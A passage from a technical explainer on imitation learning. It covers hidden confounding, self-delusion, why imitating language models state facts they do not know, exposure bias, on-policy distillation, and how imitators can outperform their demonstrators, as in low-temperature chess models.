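| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

The policies with selected inputs also received a short window of past inputs, so leaving out the bad sensor may not account for the whole difference. But a drop to zero is hard to explain any other way. The two kinds of policy did about equally well when the wind matched the demonstrations, so no test under training conditions would have revealed the fault. The method also requires someone to know the causal diagram, which is much easier for a maze the experimenters built than for a city street.

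### Two kinds of hidden cause

If no set of visible inputs passes the test, exact imitation is generally impossible without further assumptions. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) makes progress by separating what the demonstrator knew from what nobody knew. In its airline example, the pricing experts know about seasonal demand, which is missing from the data. Fluctuating operating costs also affect the final price, but the experts don't know them when they set the profit margin.

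An imitator can partly infer the season from past prices, so a longer history should help. But unknown disturbances make the same history misleading. Suppose the person steering the robot corrects by 1 degree for every centimeter it is off its line. A gust of wind pushes the robot further off and also twists its wheels, adding 1 degree to the recorded steering angle for every centimeter it adds to the offset. If gusts cause half the variance in the offset, the best-fitting rule is 1.5 degrees per centimeter, so the clone steers 50% too much.

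The robot's position before the gust began gives a way out. It helps to predict the present offset but has nothing to do with the gust. If the learner relates steering only to the part of the offset that this older position predicts, it recovers the correct 1 degree. Statisticians call the older position an *instrumental variable*. Shao and colleagues use the whole history up to k steps ago in this role, where k is the time a disturbance takes to fade, and choose the policy π for which

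E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

That is, whatever the older history hₜ₋ₖ was, the policy's errors must average out to zero.

In a simulated ticket market, plain cloning did little better than random pricing, and giving it the history as input didn't help. A method that corrected for the disturbances but ignored demand did better, and Shao and colleagues' method did best. Its lead almost disappeared when disturbances lasted 20 steps, because history that old reveals little about current demand. The method assumes that disturbances are simply added to the action and that someone knows k or an upper limit on it, which data generally cannot confirm.

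### Taking one's own choice as evidence

Self-delusion can occur even when a model predicts the demonstrator perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from many recordings of the expert without being told where the prize was.

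As a prediction of the expert, the model is flawless. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once the expert opens box 1, it infers that the prize is there:

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

Now suppose the model chooses a box. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice like any other recorded action, the same formula gives a predicted chance of a prize of 1, as it would for box 2. The true chance is 1/2, because a random pick is independent of where the prize is.

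The correct calculation treats the choice as an *intervention*, written do(·), which removes the arrow from the prize's location to the choice. The location keeps its original probabilities, and

P(prize | do(open 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The delusion does no harm if the game ends there. It matters when the model has to learn from what happens next. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, a gambler faces five slot machines. The best pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. An imitator starts with a 20 percent probability for each machine, plays machine 3 and wins nothing. Its updated probability that machine 3 is the best should be

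0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 7.7%

If it also counts its own choice as evidence, each term gets an extra factor for how likely the expert would have been to play machine 3:

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 33%

So losing makes the imitator more confident in the machine. In one sample run, the imitator played machine 3 on 19 of 20 turns, although the machine paid out only five times. Ortega and colleagues printed three such runs, and in two of them the imitator settled mainly on a wrong machine. In all three runs with the correct calculation, it moved toward the best one.

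The remedy is for the model to learn from the results of its actions but not from the actions themselves. In training, the model acts, the expert reveals what they would have done at that point, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action. DAgger uses a similar procedure for a different purpose. Its advantage shrinks as the learner's predictions improve, whereas self-delusion persists however good the model is and however much data it has. Recordings alone are generally not enough. Once the model picks a different box from the recorded expert, the rest of that recording no longer applies, and another recording that begins with the model's choice may come from a game with the prize elsewhere.

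The problem disappears if the imitator can already observe what the expert knew. If the boxes are glass, the choice of box provides no further information, and both calculations agree. They nearly agree if a label on the boxes is right 99 times in 100. An imitator that follows the label predicts a prize with probability 1, but the true probability is 0.99.

Ortega and colleagues state that self-delusion is unrelated to observational confounding, while Shao and colleagues treat it as a special case of hidden confounding. The diagrams for both problems look alike, with a hidden cause behind both action and outcome. But it's useful to distinguish them, because the robot without a radio goes wrong when it chooses, while the deluded gambler goes wrong when interpreting a choice it has already made.

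### Why a language model asserts what it cannot know

Language models that imitate human writing can have both problems. Suppose a biography site gives a birth year for 95 percent of its subjects and says "year unknown" for the rest. A model has not learned one subject's birth year, and its training data leaves 20 years equally plausible. The model minimizes its expected log loss by giving "year unknown" a probability of 5 percent and each of the 20 years a probability of 4.75 percent. It will then write the correct year 4.75 percent of the time and a wrong year, without expressing doubt, 90.25 percent of the time.

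This is a different fault from repeating a popular falsehood, since every page on the site may be correct. The writers were confident because they had looked the year up, and the model copies the confidence without the knowledge. Formally, if h stands for what the writer knew,

P(text) = Σ P(text | h) · P(h)

so sampling from a perfect imitator is the same as inventing a fact at random and then writing like someone who knows it. Self-delusion can make it worse, because once the model has written "1912", it treats that year as something a well-informed writer said.

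The opposite error occurs when the model has information the writers lack. If the writers know only 30 percent of the answers and say "I don't know" to the rest, a model that could answer 90 percent still learns to say "I don't know" 70 percent of the time. Differences in skill also cause errors. Writers who are good at mental arithmetic teach a model to skip the calculator even when its own arithmetic is poor.

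Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested how far the training answers cause this behavior. They took Llama 2 7B, a small language model, and measured how familiar it was with each trivia question by sampling 12 answers and counting the wrong ones. Then they trained three versions of it on different answers:

- With the true answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
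- With "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar questions, it increasingly said "I don't know" to new questions that were unfamiliar.
- With the same number of "I don't know" answers scattered at random, its behavior didn't depend on familiarity, so it also withheld answers it was likely to know.

In a multiple-choice test, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were always B or C. On new questions it didn't know, the model drifted toward an even split between B and C. Kang and colleagues conclude that when a model doesn't know an answer, it gives whichever blind guess did best on its unfamiliar training examples.

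Ordinary writers cannot supply the helpful labels, because these depend on what the model knows, not what the writer knows. Rewards can instead teach the model when to answer. When a correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 3 and "I don't know" earned 0, answering raised the model's expected score only if it was more than 60 percent likely to be right. The model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions under this scoring, but it learned to guess when abstaining also lost 3 points.

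Scoring longer answers requires a learned reward model, which can fail in the same way. A reward model whose unfamiliar training examples were all correct answers tended to rate any unfamiliar answer as correct. Kang and colleagues made generated biographies and plot summaries more factual by training reward models not to overrate unfamiliar answers.

### Copying an expert who sees everything

In simulation, engineers can choose what the demonstrator knows. A common method trains an expert with access to the full state of the simulation, then trains a student to copy the expert from camera images alone. The object-retrieval robot was trained this way, by a demonstrator that knew every object's position. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) compared this method with reinforcement learning directly from the images on simulated walking and running tasks.

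When the physics was deterministic, students trained with DAgger did best on all three tasks and learned faster than the reinforcement learners. Plain cloning matched them only on the easiest task. Its loss also grew with the horizon, which did not happen in Foster and colleagues' experiments, where the clone could see everything the demonstrator saw. Song and colleagues suspect that the limits on what the student can represent matter more here than a shortage of data.

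Reinforcement learning overtook the students as more random noise was added to the motors, and giving the students more past frames didn't help. In deterministic physics, every image narrows down the hidden state and what the student has already worked out stays true, but noise keeps making that knowledge out of date. In the theoretical model, where each image misleads with probability δ, the gap between expert and student over H steps can grow in proportion to δH, however long the student's memory is.

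The best expert to copy wasn't always the one trained for the conditions the student would face. Students working with a noise level of 0.2 did better copying some experts trained with more noise than copying the one trained at 0.2, by a wide margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. Song and colleagues attribute this to those experts' smoother behavior. If an expert does nearly the same thing in two similar states, a student that cannot tell the states apart loses little.

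An expert who sees everything also has no reason to gather information. If the boxes with the prize and the frog had small windows, the expert would never peek, so a student would have no peeking to copy, though a reinforcement learner could discover that peeking helps.

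## What happens when a language model is trained to imitate human writing?

Language models use behavioral cloning on a much larger scale than any robot project. They work with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and they learn from human text by predicting each token from the ones before it. Rohatgi and colleagues treat this as a special case of cloning, in which the text so far is the situation and the next token is the action. If x is a prompt and a₁ to a_H are the tokens that follow it, the model's probability for the whole continuation is

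π(a₁, …, a_H | x) = Π π(aₕ | x, a₁, …, aₕ₋₁), for h = 1 to H

Training raises the logarithm of this product for text that people wrote. This is the delivery robot's objective, with tokens in place of turns. The model has one advantage over a robot with a single camera image, because its situation includes everything written so far. But that includes the model's own mistakes, which stay in the text and affect every later prediction.

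### Many writers, one policy

The delivery robot had one demonstrator. A language model has millions, and what it learns is their mixture:

P(next token | text) = Σ P(writer | text) · P(next token | text, writer)

The prompt determines how much each kind of writer influences the prediction. Suppose doctors wrote 1 percent of the pages about chest pain, and half of their pages use the phrase "myocardial infarction", compared with one in a thousand of everyone else's. If the phrase appears in the prompt, the probability that a doctor is writing rises from 1 percent to about 83 percent, so the best prediction is mostly what a doctor would write next. The model can learn this without labels for the writers, because predicting as if it had done this calculation lowers its loss. The loss doesn't favor better writers, though, so a prompt full of spelling mistakes makes more spelling mistakes likely.

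Supervised fine-tuning continues training the model on a much smaller set of chosen answers. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) points out that pretraining and fine-tuning typically use the same objective on a fixed dataset, so only the data changes. In the formula, fine-tuning shifts the weights toward one kind of writer, whatever the prompt. A pretrained model might continue an exam question with another exam question, whereas a fine-tuned model answers it.

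The chosen answers often come from a stronger model instead of a person. This is a form of *distillation*, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* cites a 2023 finding by Gudibande and colleagues that a student can copy the teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. People who judge such a student by how its answers sound will overrate it. Style seems easier to learn than knowledge, probably because tone and layout recur in every answer, while any particular fact may appear in only one.

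### How much of the training is imitation?

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the GPU hours used at each stage of training (one GPU hour is one processor running for an hour). Pretraining took 2,664,000, and teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000. Everything afterwards, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, took 5,000, about 0.2 percent of the total. The 5,000 figure leaves out the GPU hours used to train DeepSeek-R1, a reinforcement learning model whose reasoning DeepSeek-V3 copied.

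Later reports describe a larger role for reinforcement learning. For the open model *Olmo 3* (2025), pretraining still used most of the GPU hours, but later stages took about nine days, and the developers call the share used by those stages and the repeated testing between them "non-trivial". *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes pretraining its larger model on 33 trillion tokens. The developers then trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning, and distilled them into a single model. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the coding company Cursor took an existing model, Kimi K2.5, pretrained it further on mostly code, fine-tuned it briefly and then applied reinforcement learning.

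*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share of a fixed budget to give reinforcement learning rises from about 20 percent for models with 50 million parameters to about 28 percent for models with 680 million. DeepSeek-V4's larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters, so these estimates are only weak evidence about the best split for models of that size.

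Compute is also an imperfect measure of what each stage contributes. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that on the hardest tasks a model may write more than a million tokens to learn one bit of information, whether it succeeded. That is around a millionth of the information available from pretraining per unit of compute. Reinforcement learning may still matter a lot, because a bit about whether a program works may be far more useful than a bit about which adjective a writer chose. But most of what a 2026 model has learned probably comes from imitation.

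### Exposure bias and its early remedies

During pretraining, a model always predicts the next token of a text that somebody else wrote. In use, it continues its own text. Researchers call the resulting form of covariate shift *exposure bias*. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, define it for distillation as a difference between two averages:

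exposure bias = (divergence from the teacher on the student's text) − (divergence from the teacher on the teacher's text)

If the average divergence per token is 0.05 on the teacher's text and 0.12 on the student's own, the exposure bias is 0.07.

Two groups proposed remedies in 2015. Bengio and colleagues introduced *scheduled sampling*, which replaces some of the earlier tokens in a training text with the model's own predictions, more often as training goes on. But the model is still trained to predict the next token of the original text. If that text is "She arrived in Paris" and the model's prediction replaces "in" with "on", training teaches it to write "She arrived on Paris". With DAgger, the demonstrator would instead have chosen what should follow "She arrived on".

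Ranzato and colleagues used *sequence-level training*. The model writes a complete output, such as a translation, and a formula scores it by its overlap with a human-written reference. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This method trains the model on its own text, but each output gets only one score, and overlap with a single reference is a crude measure of quality.

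### Must errors multiply?

According to a popular argument, exposure bias makes errors nearly inevitable in long outputs. If each token is right 99.9 percent of the time, a 1,000-token answer has a 37 percent chance (0.999^1,000) of being entirely right, and a 10,000-token answer has a chance below 0.01 percent. Rohatgi and colleagues mention the AI researcher Yann LeCun among those who have suggested that this kind of error growth is a fundamental limitation.

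The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every error is fatal and that errors are independent. Many tokens can vary without harm. Wang and Lv Kacuila's group distinguish "bridges", where the next token must be exact, from "gardens", where several tokens would work. Changing a plus sign to a minus sign can ruin a derivation, while changing "excellent" to "great" usually doesn't matter. A model may also notice an error and fix it. The table keeps the error rate at 0.1 percent and relaxes one assumption at a time.

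| Tokens | Every error is fatal | Only 1 token in 100 must be exact | The model repairs 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90% | 61% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 37% | 0.7% |

These changes only postpone the collapse. Dropping the assumption that errors are independent makes a bigger difference. An average of one error per 1,000-token answer could mean that one answer in ten has ten errors and the other nine have none. In that case, 90 percent of answers have no errors, instead of 37 percent. Errors on hard questions probably cluster this way.

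Performance on long tasks also contradicts the simple version. The Oxford estimate assumes that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take it about a million tokens. If errors were independent and each one fatal, the error rate would have to be about 0.00007 percent per token. Reinforcement learning partly explains such long runs, so they are weaker evidence about a model trained only to imitate.

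Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested imitation more directly. They used reinforcement learning to turn a small model into an expert at arithmetic puzzles or mathematics problems, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the expert's answers. The student could represent the expert exactly because the two had the same architecture. It matched the expert's accuracy, and training on its own text brought no further gain. When the answers came from a source the student couldn't imitate exactly, such as a much larger model, the student fell well short. These results agree with the theory of Foster and colleagues and of Rohatgi and colleagues, and suggest that length alone is not the problem.

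A language model can recover from earlier mistakes in a text, but it often fails to. In *Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a weaker model started competition mathematics problems and a stronger one finished them. The stronger model, Qwen3-4B, solved 61 percent of the problems by itself, 29 percent when it took over halfway through the weaker model's attempt, and 22 percent when it took over at the 90 percent mark. The weaker model solved only 12 percent alone, so even the late takeovers rescued some failing attempts. Recovery also depends partly on training. After the stronger model practiced finishing such attempts, with a reward for correct answers, it solved 48 percent of the problems when it took over at the 90 percent mark.

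Some evidence suggests that drift grows with length. *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared a student's next-token predictions after its own reasoning and after its teacher's reasoning on the same problems. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions increased as the texts got longer. But two correct solutions worded differently would also lead to different predictions, so this measure includes harmless variation as well as real error.

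### Grading the student's own text

*On-policy distillation* applies DAgger's idea to language models. "On-policy" means that the student learns from text it has written itself, while "off-policy" training uses text from another source. Thinking Machines Lab describes a version that repeats four steps:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token of that answer. This takes a single pass over the text, so the teacher writes nothing.
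3. Each token gets a penalty equal to the logarithm of the student's probability minus the logarithm of the teacher's.
4. An update makes tokens with high penalties less likely and tokens with negative penalties more likely.

The average penalty is the KL divergence from student to teacher, the reverse of the direction that cloning uses:

KL(π_student ‖ π_teacher) = E[ ln π_student(xₜ₊₁ | x₁…xₜ) − ln π_teacher(xₜ₊₁ | x₁…xₜ) ]

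The average is over text x that the student wrote. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher would have given it 0.03, the penalty is ln 20, or about 3. If the student gave it 0.3 and the teacher would have given it 0.6, the penalty is about −0.69.

In one example, the student was asked how many whole ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan. It treated the question as plain arithmetic and got it wrong. The largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the mistaken line of reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed naturally from the earlier tokens. Reinforcement learning would have provided only a signal that the whole answer was wrong.

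In on-policy distillation, the demonstrator grades the choice the student already made, rather than supplying the right one as in DAgger, and training then moves on to new text. The method also requires a probability for every token. A person cannot supply these, so the demonstrator is another model, although that model learned from human writing.

The reverse KL is averaged over the student's text, so it applies only to tokens the student generates. If a student lacks some knowledge entirely, it may never generate the tokens that a teacher could reward. Thinking Machines Lab therefore starts with ordinary fine-tuning, which can introduce new tokens, and then uses on-policy distillation.

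The Qwen team at Alibaba reported the best-known results, which Thinking Machines Lab reproduces. AIME'24 is a difficult high-school mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Training of the small Qwen3 model | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teacher answers | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
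| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better scores with a tenth of the compute. The comparison excludes the compute used to create the teacher, so it applies to a laboratory that already has one.

In its own replication, Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 400,000 answers from a teacher model, and it scored 60 percent on AIME'24. About 150 updates of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70 percent. The lab estimates that reaching 70 percent by further fine-tuning would have taken 9 times as much compute if the teacher's answers already existed, and about 30 times as much if the teacher had to write them. The lab did not run this longer fine-tuning, but extended a trend line to estimate that it would take about two million answers.

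### The noisy-expert theorem

If cloning is as good as Foster and colleagues proved, it is puzzling that on-policy distillation so often beats it. Zhang and Gai's group attribute the advantage to students that cannot represent their teachers. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, object that it also appears when student and teacher share an architecture, and blame errors made by the teacher. In their model, a clean expert π* would do the task well, but the learner has access only to a noisy version:

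π_η = (1 − η)π* + ην

At each step, the noisy expert makes a random choice from ν with probability η. The learner's goal is to match the clean expert.

With recordings alone, the number of runs needed can grow in proportion to (1 − η)^−(H+2), where η is the expert's chance of a slip at each step and H is the number of steps in a run. The noisy expert completes H steps without a slip in only (1 − η)^H of runs. If η is 5 percent, 0.6 percent of runs are flawless after 100 steps and 0.004 percent after 200, so the recordings contain almost no examples of how a flawless run continues. This is the same multiplication as in the popular argument, but here it applies to slips in the training data.

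A learner that acts for itself doesn't have to repeat the noisy expert's mistakes. It can reach step 100 on a good path and ask the expert what to do there, and the noise in the answers averages out over many runs. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of runs required then grows at most with H². Going from 100 to 200 steps multiplies it by 4, compared with 169 for recordings. These figures assume that the learner knows η and ν. A related method works without that knowledge if the clean expert is deterministic and the noise is limited and spread over many actions, and the number of runs then doesn't depend on the horizon.

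The experiments support the theorem better than they support ordinary on-policy distillation. In one task, small models added 31 numbers step by step, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. With a clean teacher, plain cloning learned fastest. When the teacher had a 20 percent chance at each token of making its first mistake, after which it wrote random tokens, both cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing. Only Sriraman and colleagues' variant, in which the student always writes its most likely token, reached perfect accuracy. On school mathematics problems with a teacher so noisy that it scored zero, only one of the variant's two versions learned anything. So noise in the teacher can explain why it helps a student to learn from its own attempts, but standard on-policy distillation doesn't fully exploit that advantage.

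### Can careful tuning close the gap?

In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (October 2026) presented evidence that the practical advantage of on-policy distillation is often smaller than published comparisons suggest. They trained three specialist teachers from one starting model, distilled them back into a copy of that model, and tuned each distillation method separately. For an 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on recorded answers and on-policy distillation each recovered 98 to 99 percent of what the teachers had gained. Three smaller models gave similar results. But on-policy distillation used 383 GPU hours with one set of teachers and 416 with another, compared with 26 and 18 for fine-tuning. These totals exclude the one-time computation needed to generate the teachers' answers.

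Xie and colleagues also repeated four published comparisons. They tuned the learning rate for both methods in each comparison and fine-tuned only on correct teacher answers.

| Comparison | On-policy lead as published, in points | Lead after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| SKD | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| TCOD | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| ReOPD | 6.0 | 0.1 |

Three of the four repeats used the test benchmarks for tuning, so the exact gaps are less reliable than the overall pattern. In the main study, which kept separate data for tuning, discarding failed answers raised recovery by 6.5 to 7 percentage points for fine-tuning but by at most 1.6 for on-policy distillation. This is roughly what the noisy-expert theorem predicts, since discarding failures removes much of the teacher's noise from the recordings. But discarding failures requires checking answers, which is easier for mathematics than for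 advice.

When the teachers were larger than the student, on-policy training still had one clear benefit, which was that the student lost less performance on tasks outside the training. With 8-billion-parameter teachers for three interactive tasks and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, fine-tuning recovered 99 percent of the teachers' gains and on-policy distillation only 73 percent. But on tasks outside the training, the fine-tuned student lost 14.8 points and the distilled student lost 3.3, probably because training a student on its own text changes its existing behavior less.

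The results of Xie and colleagues make it doubtful that exposure bias is a serious obstacle when the recordings are clean and the student can represent the teacher. They don't contradict the Qwen3 figures, which compare on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning instead of with more fine-tuning. Wang and Lv Kacuila's group reduced exposure bias without using any student text, by training on a mixture of the teacher's sampled tokens and its full probabilities. Their students did better than several trained on-policy, and training them took about a tenth of the resources.

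### When the teacher cannot follow

On-policy distillation also depends on how well the teacher grades text it would never have written. The fall from 61 to 29 percent in the takeover experiment suggests that a teacher may grade the second half of a student's attempt badly. The experiment didn't include a comparison with the teacher's own half-finished attempts, so some of the fall may reflect longer or harder starting points. Still, the student's average score rose from 31.5 to 35.3 percent when the original teacher was replaced in distillation by the adapted one, which had practiced finishing students' attempts. Wang and Yan's group instead had the teacher take over from the last point where the student's reasoning was sound, which improved results by about 3 percent on average.

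A teacher's benchmark score is a poor guide to whether distillation will work. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that two teachers with similar scores could produce quite different students. The more effective teacher shared more of its likely next tokens with the student from the start. When the teacher's and student's predictions differed too much, it helped to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers first. The teacher's grades also became less reliable later in long answers.

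In one experiment, Li and Zuo's group used on-policy distillation to train a 1.5-billion-parameter student, already improved through reinforcement learning, to imitate a 7-billion-parameter teacher that scored slightly higher. The student fell to about the level it had reached before reinforcement learning. Distilling it toward its own earlier version had almost the same effect. The teacher and the earlier version came from the same family and had learned from similar data, so they graded the student's text in nearly the same way. Distillation made the student more like its teacher even though this lowered the student's score.

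## Can an imitator outperform the people it copies?

If training can make a student more like its teacher even when this lowers its score, it seems unlikely to produce a student that outdoes everyone it learned from. For an exact copy, that is a theorem. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider k demonstrators who all face the same situations, and a learner with unlimited data that minimizes the log loss. The learner ends up with the average of their policies:

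π̄(a | s) = (1/k) · Σ πᵢ(a | s)

Expected reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so the learner's reward is the average of the demonstrators' rewards and can't exceed the best demonstrator's. If three couriers choose the best turn 50, 70 and 90 percent of the time, the learner chooses it 70 percent of the time.

### Sampling at low temperature

The theorem applies to a model that picks actions with exactly the probabilities it learned. People who use language models often sharpen those probabilities first, with a setting called *temperature*, written τ:

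π_τ(a | s) = π(a | s)^(1/τ) / Σ π(a′ | s)^(1/τ)

A sampling temperature of τ = 1 leaves the model's action probabilities unchanged. As τ falls toward zero, the model almost always picks its most likely action, the one that would get the most votes from the demonstrators.

Suppose a chess position has five plausible moves. In one case, every demonstrator plays the right move 60 percent of the time and spreads their errors evenly over the other four. In another, 60 percent of the demonstrators make the same tempting mistake and the rest play the right move.

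| Temperature | Right move, scattered errors | Right move, shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

When the demonstrators' errors are scattered, the right move wins the vote if it is more common than any single wrong move, even without a majority. Zhang and Zhu's group prove that the effect also works with a single demonstrator who sometimes chooses at random but otherwise plays perfectly. When the demonstrators share an error, lowering the temperature makes the model worse than the people it copied.

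In both cases, the model is trained by ordinary cloning. It departs from its demonstrators only when it acts, and it improves on them because it no longer imitates them exactly.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang and Zhu's group tested this on chess games from the website Lichess. They trained three models, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the text of a game record one character at a time. The first model learned only from players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The training data did not include board positions, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three levels of difficulty, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

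At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their data. At a temperature of 1, they didn't surpass those players. The third model didn't surpass the players in its data at any temperature.

Most of the gain came from a few positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the first model's chance of winning by 2.2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits how weak players lose, which is by playing reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment. If different people blunder in different ways, the vote removes the blunders.

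The researchers think the third model failed because its data was less diverse. In positions common enough to compare, players rated up to 1500 varied their moves less than those rated up to 1300, who varied less than those rated up to 1000. They say a 1000-rated player may resemble a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. Three datasets are weak evidence for this, though, and the comparison leaves out most of the middlegame, where nearly every position is unique. All three models also stopped at about the same rating, which would happen if 1500 were the limit for a model of this size playing without a board.

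An older project suggests that the voting effect continues above 1500. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe nine networks, each trained to predict human moves at one level from 1100 to 1900. Each network plays above the level it learned from. The researchers' explanation is that playing the 1100 version is like playing "a committee of 1100-rated players". Looking ahead cannot be the reason, because Maia is meant to be run with search switched off, according to the project's code page, *maia chess*. Maia still blunders. When a person makes a terrible mistake, Maia predicts that exact mistake more than a quarter of the time, so many of these errors are shared among players and a vote would not remove them.

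Zhang and Zhu's group also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. This shows that the models can outperform their own random samples, which is a weaker result than outperforming the people who wrote their training text. The group adds that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

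### Specialists, and facts that nobody put together

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes voting from two other ways an imitator can outperform the people it copies. It tests all three with simulated experts who write about a fictional world. The facts of that world form a network of people, countries, jobs and so on, and each expert is wrong about some of them.

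In the voting test, each expert knew only 20 percent of the facts and had independent false beliefs about the rest. A small model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80 percent of questions correctly at temperature 0, but its accuracy stayed close to the experts' at temperature 1.

The second way is to rely on the right specialist for each question. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer are each right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 10 percent in the other's, so that both average 50 percent over the two fields. If the specialist writes 80 percent of the text in each field, an exact copy is right

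0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

of the time, without any change of temperature. The theorem about exact copies doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to answer every question. But if outsiders write 80 percent of the text, the copy is right only 26 percent of the time. Abreu and colleagues prove that with two experts, this way of winning requires each to write more, on the whole, where that expert has the advantage. In their experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy with enough experts, even when each expert knew 1 percent of the facts, and accuracy rised or fell with how strictly the experts kept to their own subjects.

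The third way is to combine what different people know. One expert might know which country a singer was born in and another might know that country's capital, while nobody knows both. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on single facts, plus 80,000 examples of two facts joined by an expert who knew both. It learned the single facts almost perfectly, but on questions that needed facts from two experts it scored 34 percent, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing rule. Rephrasing the single facts in different ways raised the score to 37 percent. Letting the model write down the intermediate answer raised it to over 60 percent, but this turns the problem back into choosing the right specialist twice, once for each fact.

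The evidence is strong for voting and for specialists, at least in an artificial world, and weaker for combination. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their account leaves out "skill discovery", the learning of skills that none of the demonstrators had. It also doesn't cover abilities that people never display but that predicting them might require, or imitation of a person who has help or extra time. The mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026 don't show how far imitation alone can go, because developers also trained those systems by reinforcement learning.

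### Telling the learner which runs went well

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an imitator cannot improve on its demonstrator without a reward or some other correcting signal. The chess models show that it can when different people make different errors. But when people share an error, the imitator needs outside information about which behavior is better. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis provide this by letting their learner collect rewards from the environment as it practices.

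The simplest option is to discard the bad runs and clone the rest. The clone is then trained to match the average of the remaining runs, which can be well above the person's overall average. But bad runs also contain useful information. Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, studied tasks that people can hardly do by remote control, such as making a robot carry a plate of loose tomatoes. Operators succeeded in at most 10 percent of attempts until software began to block risky commands, which raised their success rate to between 70 and 90 percent. Policies trained on all the attempts did better than policies trained on the successes alone, though part of this advantage may come from having more examples.

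*Outcome conditioning* trains the policy on every run, with the run's result as an extra input. The policy learns π(a | s, R), the probability of action a in state s among runs that ended with total reward R, and at run time the user sets R to a high value. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) argues that bad runs are useful because each one perfectly demonstrates how to get a bad result. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (2022) calls the general method outcome-conditioned behavioral cloning.

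This method goes wrong when results depend on luck. Suppose the delivery robot can use a road that always takes 20 minutes, or a drawbridge that takes 10 minutes on one day in five and 40 minutes on the others. Every 10-minute run in the record used the drawbridge, so a policy asked for a 10-minute delivery always takes it, and averages 34 minutes. A policy trained only on the fastest runs would make the same mistake. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) uses a similar gambling example to show that unlimited data doesn't help. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) notes that the method is popular mainly where chance plays no part and the demonstrations are nearly expert.

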